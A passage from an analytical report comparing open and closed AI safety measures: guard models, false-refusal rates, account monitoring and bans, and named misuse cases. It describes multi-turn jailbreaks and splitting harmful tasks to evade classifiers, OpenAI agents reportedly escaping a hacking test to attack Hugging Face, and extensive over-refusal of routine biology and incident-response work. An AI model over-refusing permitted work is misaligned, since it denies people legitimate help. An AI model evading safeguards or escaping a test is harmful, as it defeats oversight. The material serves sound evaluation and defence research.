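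The network equipment company Cisco got much more alarming results from a different test, which measured how often an attacker could obtain prohibited content by chatting with gpt-oss-safeguard and with the ordinary gpt-oss models. Among the larger models, single-message attacks succeeded 12.3 percent of the time on the safeguard version and 7.2 percent on the ordinary one. When the attacker could refine the request over several turns, the rates rose to 78.6 and 61.2 percent. The smaller safeguard version also did worse than the ordinary model of its size.

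These figures measure how often the model writes something harmful when a person talks to it, but a guard's job is to label text it didn't write. Testing that means giving it a policy and a set of labelled texts, then counting the misses and false alarms, as LatchBio did. Cisco acknowledges that OpenAI didn't intend the safeguard models for chat, but argues that the test still matters because anyone can download and deploy them that way. That is a fair reason to warn people against using the model as an assistant, but 78.6 percent is not the share of attacks that get past a chatbot with gpt-oss-safeguard in front of it. Cisco sells a product that adds protection to AI systems, so it benefits if customers conclude that no model is safe without one.

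### Guards tuned to the same refusal rate

McKenzie and colleagues built whole systems from open parts, placing different guards around the same open model, Qwen3-14B, as both input and output filters. They adjusted the thresholds until every combination refused 15 percent of a set of harmless queries, a control that most tests neglect. A guard therefore couldn't score well by blocking more of everything, and any difference in the number of successful attacks came from how well the guards distinguished harmful from harmless text.

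They ran three known automated attacks using two sets of harmful requests. StrongREJECT covers a broad range of subjects, and ClearHarm contains only requests that nobody could answer without revealing information that might cause severe harm. Many of the guarded systems did very poorly, and most let through more of the ClearHarm requests than of the StrongREJECT ones.

The best guard was Google's Gemma 2, a general-purpose model with 9 billion parameters, which the researchers prompted with a few labelled examples of harmful and harmless text but did not train further. It did better than ShieldGemma, which Google had built from the same model specifically as a guard, and it stopped all three attacks on ClearHarm. However, an attack that the researchers designed for layered defences got past this system on most ClearHarm requests, so stopping older attacks is weak evidence that a system is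 secure.

The 15 percent refusal rate makes the guards look more protective than they would be in use. McKenzie and colleagues call it impractically high for most applications and say that it favours the defender. Anthropic's latest published classifiers blocked 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude. Harmless test queries are more likely to be blocked than everyday traffic, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but a host willing to block 1 percent of its customers' requests would still need a much more lenient threshold than these guards had. Nobody has shown that an open guard keeps its protection at such a threshold.

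### What closed services refuse in biology

Closed services also refuse legitimate requests, and in biology they do so often. Wintermute and colleagues ran the full version of the benchmark, with 61 routine tasks and 46 hidden threats, on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Each model worked as an agent with access to the data files. They tested 16 combinations of model and harness, ran each one three times per task, and counted API blocks separately from model refusals.

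Refusals ranged from 7 to 74 percent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 percent on the threats. Nearly every combination refused routine work more often than threats, which gives a negative J, and Anthropic's Opus models had the highest refusal rates on both. Across the combinations, the two rates had a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues infer that the filters react to the wording of a request. The routine tasks contain many words such as "pathogen", and the researchers wrote the threats to avoid them.

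Most of the refusals came from the providers' filters. OpenAI's filter blocked 40 percent of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, and the model itself refused another 4 percent. In a second version of the test, the researchers asked the models only to judge whether each task was acceptable. GPT-5.5 and Grok recognised between 14.5 and 19.6 percent of the threats in this version, compared with 13 percent when they were just given the task. This improvement is tentative because the filters blocked so many requests that few judgements were left to count.

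Refusing a routine task isn't always an error. Wintermute and colleagues chose work published in journals, but some of it could help a criminal, and a company may decide to refuse such work from strangers. Missing the hidden threats is harder to excuse. A provider that refuses most routine virology but misses most concealed toxins gets little protection against a careful adversary from its strict filters.

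A model that seems cautious may only be refusing everything on a subject. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 open and closed models the same 141 questions about protein design. Each group of three questions sets the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, and either a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. Strict refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent across the models.

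Grok 4.20 best separated the harmless proteins from the most dangerous ones, with a J of 0.787, although it ranked only seventh in how much it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65 percent lower than its predecessors and was no better at catching the dangerous group, so it was presumably refusing more of the harmless group. A ranking that counted only refusals of dangerous prompts would have shown steady performance.

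Weidener and colleagues attribute Anthropic's high refusal rates to its service more than to its weights, because 99.8 percent of those refusals carried the same reason code. The Claude models' refusal rates also varied by at most 6.7 points across four wordings of the system prompt, while those of the other models tested varied by 27 to 87 points. An operator can therefore change how often many models refuse by rewording the system prompt, but has little influence over a provider's filter.

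### Claude Fable 5 in its first weeks

Anthropic's Fable 5 is the clearest case of a company deliberately accepting false refusals. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that slightly disguised harmful requests are also blocked. It calls this a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

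Users started complaining as soon as the model came out in June 2026. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* lists bug reports about blocks on harmless messages and on editing a security specialist's résumé. An immunologist complained that the word "cancer" set off the biosecurity filter.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a small test of false refusals in which an unnamed tester sent 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam for language models, to Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

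| Subject | Questions blocked on Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Nobody has reviewed the test, and Anthropic has since retrained the filter, so the result may not hold for the current version. Still, the test used the same questions and software for both models, and the difference was large, since the filter blocked every question in high-school biology.

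Blocks also affected the model's results on ability tests. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused 9 percent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but still got the highest score yet recorded, 53 percent. Its ranking fell considerably on tests that counted refusals as failures.

After researchers at Amazon found a way past the cyber safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless requests in everyday coding. A separate set of safeguards limited help with building rival AI models, and at first users couldn't tell when they applied. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that this was "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and made them visible. Outsiders can't count false refusals that a service hides, so anyone testing the model during that period would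 have attributed the lower performance to a weaker model.

The August update, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent, mostly helped students, patients and doctors. Anthropic said then that Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and so was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A scientist whose request is wrongly blocked in Anthropic's apps still gets an answer, but a worse one from the weaker model. In the small test, which ran through Anthropic's coding tool, a blocked request returned only an error message.

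### Hugging Face's investigators

Closed AI services' filters blocked Hugging Face's investigators as they responded to an attack in July 2026. The attackers were OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test of their hacking skills, which OpenAI ran with some safeguards switched off. The investigators had more than 17,000 logged events to reconstruct, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), which summarises a post-mortem by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit.

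The refusals are understandable because an investigator has to paste in the attacker's commands and exploits to find out what the attacker did, and that text is hard for a filter to distinguish from a request to carry out an attack. Hugging Face finished the work with GLM-5.2 running on its own machines.

According to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, Hugging Face now advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. Its reasons are to avoid "guardrail lockout" and to keep stolen credentials and attack data within the defenders' own systems. The second reason would apply even if closed services never refused a request.

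CAISI and SaferAI had criticised GLM-5.2 for taking on exploit work without refusing. This behaviour lowered its scores in their tests but made it useful to Hugging Face. Nvidia cites the incident as proof that defenders need open models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answers that open models may help attackers more than defenders in some fields, and that rigorous tests before release should settle the matter. One incident can't resolve this disagreement, but it does show that a false refusal can seriously hinder defenders.

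### Comparing at the same false-refusal rate

Open and closed systems can both lower their violation rates by refusing more, so a fair comparison of guarded systems has to hold the false-refusal rate fixed, as McKenzie and colleagues did for their guards. In this invented example, a closed service gives harmful answers to 3 percent of harmful prompts and refuses 8 percent of harmless ones. An open model without a guard gives harmful answers to 8 percent of harmful prompts and refuses 2 percent of harmless ones. The tester adds a guard to the open model and tries three thresholds.

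| Set-up | Harmful answers the guard catches | Harmless requests the guard blocks | Violation rate | False-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service | Unknown | Unknown | 3% | 8% |
| Open model, no guard | None | None | 8% | 2% |
| Open model, lenient guard | 25% | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| Open model, medium guard | 50% | 6% | 4% | 8% |
| Open model, strict guard | 80% | 20% | 1.6% | 22% |

The false-refusal rates combine the model's own refusals with the guard's blocks. With the medium guard, the model refuses 2 percent of harmless requests and the guard blocks 6 percent of the rest, for a total of about 8 percent.

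At the same false-refusal rate, the closed service leads by 1 point, so in this example the guard closes four fifths of the gap. A company that sells guards could publish only the last row and claim that an open model beats the closed service, and the closed provider could publish only the second row and claim a 5-point lead.

Outsiders can run this kind of test even though they can't change the filters on a closed service. They can measure the service's false-refusal rate and adjust their own guard's threshold until the two rates match. Measuring a rate of 8 percent to within one percentage point takes about 2,800 harmless prompts, far more than any of the biology tests above used. Guards that return only a yes or a no, as Llama Guard 4 did in LatchBio's test, are harder to adjust than guards that return a score.

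The harmless prompts also have to reflect the intended use. A tester measuring Fable 5 in June would have found no false refusals on mathematics and philosophy questions, but a false refusal on every high-school biology question. A hospital should match false-refusal rates on clinical questions and a security team on its own incident logs, and the two may rank different systems first.

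## What monitoring and account enforcement add

Guard models and filters judge one request or one exchange at a time, so they can miss an attack that isn't apparent from any single request. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an Iranian group that used free Claude accounts to build malware and a phishing site. Claude refused nine out of ten of the group's openly malicious requests. The safeguards did worse when the group broke the work into ordinary-looking web-development tasks and spread them over later, smaller sessions. A benchmark made up of only the openly malicious requests would have measured a violation rate of 10 percent and missed the rest of the project.

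To catch such a group, a provider has to examine a customer's activity over weeks, across sessions and sometimes across accounts. Closed providers can then act against the person as well as the request.

### From a flagged request to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the team that does this work, lists six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. In a case from May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The applicants wanted to find mutations that make the virus spread better and evade immunity. A benchmark would have recorded only a successful block, but Anthropic's investigators kept looking because a military research institute was to carry out the work.

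Investigators found that the request would normally have come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform routed its traffic through the United States to hide where its users were. Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told the authorities and other affected AI companies. It also uses what it learns from such cases to improve its classifiers.

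Requests from one account are easy to link. Investigators connect different accounts through shared features, such as proxies and other network infrastructure. When Anthropic's systems detect signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, they can require the user to prove their identity, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail the check.

Some leads come from outside the company. OpenAI started investigating a Cambodian scam ring after a tip from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Other leads come from what users share with the model. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation whose members had ChatGPT polish work reports that revealed how they tried to avoid detection.

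The scale of enforcement varies with the kind of abuse. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse over a year, which it found through automated safeguards and human investigations. OpenAI acts on thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week to counter campaigns to copy its models, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). Most of those decisions are presumably automatic, because there are too many accounts to investigate by hand.

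### Five cases in biology

The same Anthropic report describes five cases of scientists using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic withheld the scientists' names and countries and does not claim that they intended harm.

| Research | What the filter did | What enforcement added |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Blocked the requests | Uncovered the platform behind them |
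| Bird flu and its adaptation to mammals | Blocked such work on stronger models, so the researcher used weak ones | A ban, after weeks of use and thousands of messages |
| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | Let the work through | Exposed a reseller with more than a dozen customers |
| Venom peptides | Let most of the work through | A ban for use from an unsupported region |
| Redesigned toxins | Let most of the work through | A ban for use from an unsupported region |

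Enforcement added most in the chikungunya case, where one blocked request led to the discovery of a network. In the last three cases the classifier did little or nothing, so only evidence about the accounts could have stopped the work. Anthropic says this was by design in the venom and toxin cases, because the classifier is meant to keep novices away from known weapons, whereas these scientists were studying new compounds that could become medicines or poisons.

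The stated reason for the last two bans was location. A scientist who did the same work from a supported country might have kept the account, so these bans are weak evidence that monitoring can recognise dangerous biology. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### A benchmark for harm spread over many requests

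Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much an attacker gains by splitting up a harmful task, and whether a provider can notice. Their attacker has a weak open model that refuses nothing and access to a strong model with safeguards. The weak model splits a harmful question into innocent-looking ones, the strong model answers those, and the weak model combines the answers. The attacker's gain is

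uplift = share of tasks solved with the strong model's help − share solved by the weak model alone

This measure requires questions that are too hard for the weak model and harmful enough for a safe model to refuse. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology and cybersecurity. They kept a question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, Claude refused it, and weak models got it wrong in at least four of five attempts. About 1 percent of the candidates met these criteria, which left 50 questions in biology. The answer key comes from agreement between models, not from experts, so some of the answers may be wrong.

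| Strong model | Correct when asked directly | Correct with the best jailbreak | Correct when the question was split up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting the question helped most against GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks best. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions when asked directly, splitting added nothing over a jailbreak. The weak model alone did about as well as guessing, which would score roughly 25 percent if each question has four options, so the uplift from GPT-5 was about 25 points. The gains in cybersecurity were smaller.

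Brown and colleagues then tested detectors, reporting each result as an AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random harmful case a higher score than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard 3, judging single requests, reached 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the split-up questions. After training on examples of the same attacks, it reached 0.89 and 0.76.

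They also built a detector that judges users. It scores each request and saves up to 30 of the user's most suspicious ones. With every new request, a second model reads the saved list and decides whether to cut the user off. Judging users instead of single requests raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B as the second model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the retrained Llama Guard.

If a detector reads only the latest requests, an attacker can push harmful ones out of view by sending many harmless questions. To counter this, this detector saves the worst requests. Even so, when attackers diluted their requests in this way, false alarms rose sharply for every detector in the study.

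False alarms matter more for a ban than for a single block, because an innocent customer loses the whole service. In this invented example, a provider has a million users, 100 of them attackers. Its detector catches 80 percent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else:

attackers among flagged users = 80 / (80 + 9,999) = 0.8 percent

A detector that good would have an AUC of about 0.9, better than any user-level result in the study, but only one in 126 users it flagged would be an attacker. This is a strong reason for staff to review flagged accounts before banning them. Real customers should be easier to tell apart from attackers than the benchmark's harmless users, who also asked about worrying subjects in biology. But the benchmark makes detection easier by assuming that the provider can trace all of an attacker's requests to one person.

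### Harm before the ban, and users who come back

Enforcement often comes late. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that an Iranian operation used ChatGPT to edit and pitch articles under invented journalists' names, and that about a dozen outlets published nearly 100 of them between July 2025 and October 2026. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account but says the ban doesn't affect the finished system, because it runs on a local model.

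Banned users also return. The operator of the chikungunya platform returned within days and later used new consumer subscriptions under new identities. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian influence operation that returned after an earlier ban and wrote video prompts that seemed meant for other companies' models. Brown and colleagues argue that changing accounts takes attackers time and money and can itself look suspicious. This burden seems to have been small for the chikungunya platform's developers, who bought access from grey-market resellers.

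Attackers can also move to a less restrictive provider, as FAR.AI warned. The chikungunya platform's developers added software that sent biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of that code because the developers presented it as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic also reports that Z.ai tried to copy the cyber skills of Claude Fable 5, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model.

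Neither the companies nor outsiders can tell how much misuse goes undetected. Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel rather than typical, and CNA notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts its October report covered. Anthropic believes it was the first company to publish evidence of possible biological weapons misuse on its own platform. A provider that publishes no such cases may have less misuse, weaker monitoring or a different communications policy. A higher number of published bans is therefore not evidence that a service is more dangerous or safer.

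### Why tests miss enforcement

Outside testers usually work under conditions that prevent much of this monitoring. The Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic used settings that store no content for its outside evaluations. Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai said they neither log nor keep testers' inputs and outputs, and OpenAI offered the same on request where technically feasible. Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories should not store or analyse test runs without the testers' express permission. These practices protect the testers' questions, but a provider that keeps nothing can't link requests made on different days.

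Tests are also short. No outside tester had continuous access to GPT-5 for more than three weeks before its release, and the longest period for Gemini 2.5 Pro was three to five weeks. The bird-flu researcher used Claude for several weeks before the ban.

Violation rates also don't record account bans. If a provider closed a tester's account after 40 of 300 prompts, the tester could open another account, ask for an exemption or count the remaining 260 prompts as blocked, and each choice would give a different score.

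Leaving bans out of a safety comparison makes the most difference for services that are already hard to jailbreak. Suppose every jailbreak attempt carries a 1 percent risk of a ban. FAR.AI's random search found a universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 about once in 16 attempts, so an attacker would have an 85 percent chance of making 16 attempts without a ban. An attacker who needed 1,000 attempts would lose about ten accounts. Whether those bans would stop the attacker depends on how hard it is to get new accounts.

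Anthropic's monitoring also revealed a possible problem with tests of open models. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. By its account, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, and DeepSeek selected users of certain coding tools, including Claude Code. Anthropic competes with both companies, and the claim rests on its own evidence. If Anthropic is right, testers who used Kimi or DeepSeek through the developer's API in mid-2026 may have scored some of Claude's answers. Superagent tested both models that way in July 2026, though there is no evidence that its requests were forwarded. Testers who run the downloaded weights avoid this problem.

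### Wider access for verified users

A provider can rarely be sure what a user intends from a biology request or a request for an exploit. Anthropic concludes from its biology cases that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. In these programmes, the provider checks the applicant's identity and institution, then loosens particular filters for that account. It keeps enough data to detect misuse of the account and still filters the most dangerous subjects. Anthropic's programme for security professionals and its restricted release of Claude Mythos 5 work on the same principle.

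An institutional check would not have settled every case. The bird-flu researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context, and several of the others had state support, so the provider still has to decide which institutions to trust. Criminals can also steal a legitimate customer's access. In one cyber case, attackers used a stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

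### What a host can copy

A company that hosts an open model for customers can copy most of this by requiring accounts, keeping logs, checking identities and banning people. Brown and colleagues built their detectors from open models, and their user-level detector needs only a short list of saved requests and one extra model call per request. A small host would have fewer investigators than Anthropic and fewer contacts at other companies to send it leads.

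A ban also restricts a user less when the model's weights are open. Someone banned from Claude has to find a reseller or use another model, while someone banned by one host of GLM-5.2 can get the same model from another host or download the weights. Bans would work better if hosts shared information about banned users, but nobody can make every host take part.

None of these measures works once a model runs on private machines. CBS News notes that Anthropic could discover the possible biological weapons work partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees. Closed providers also see less of what users do when they sell access with no data retention. For example, the chikungunya platform's users kept reaching Claude through such channels.

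Many projects use both open and closed models. One Chinese researcher built software for targeting air defences with Claude while running another model on an internal network. Anthropic could ban the accounts, but the researcher kept the other model.
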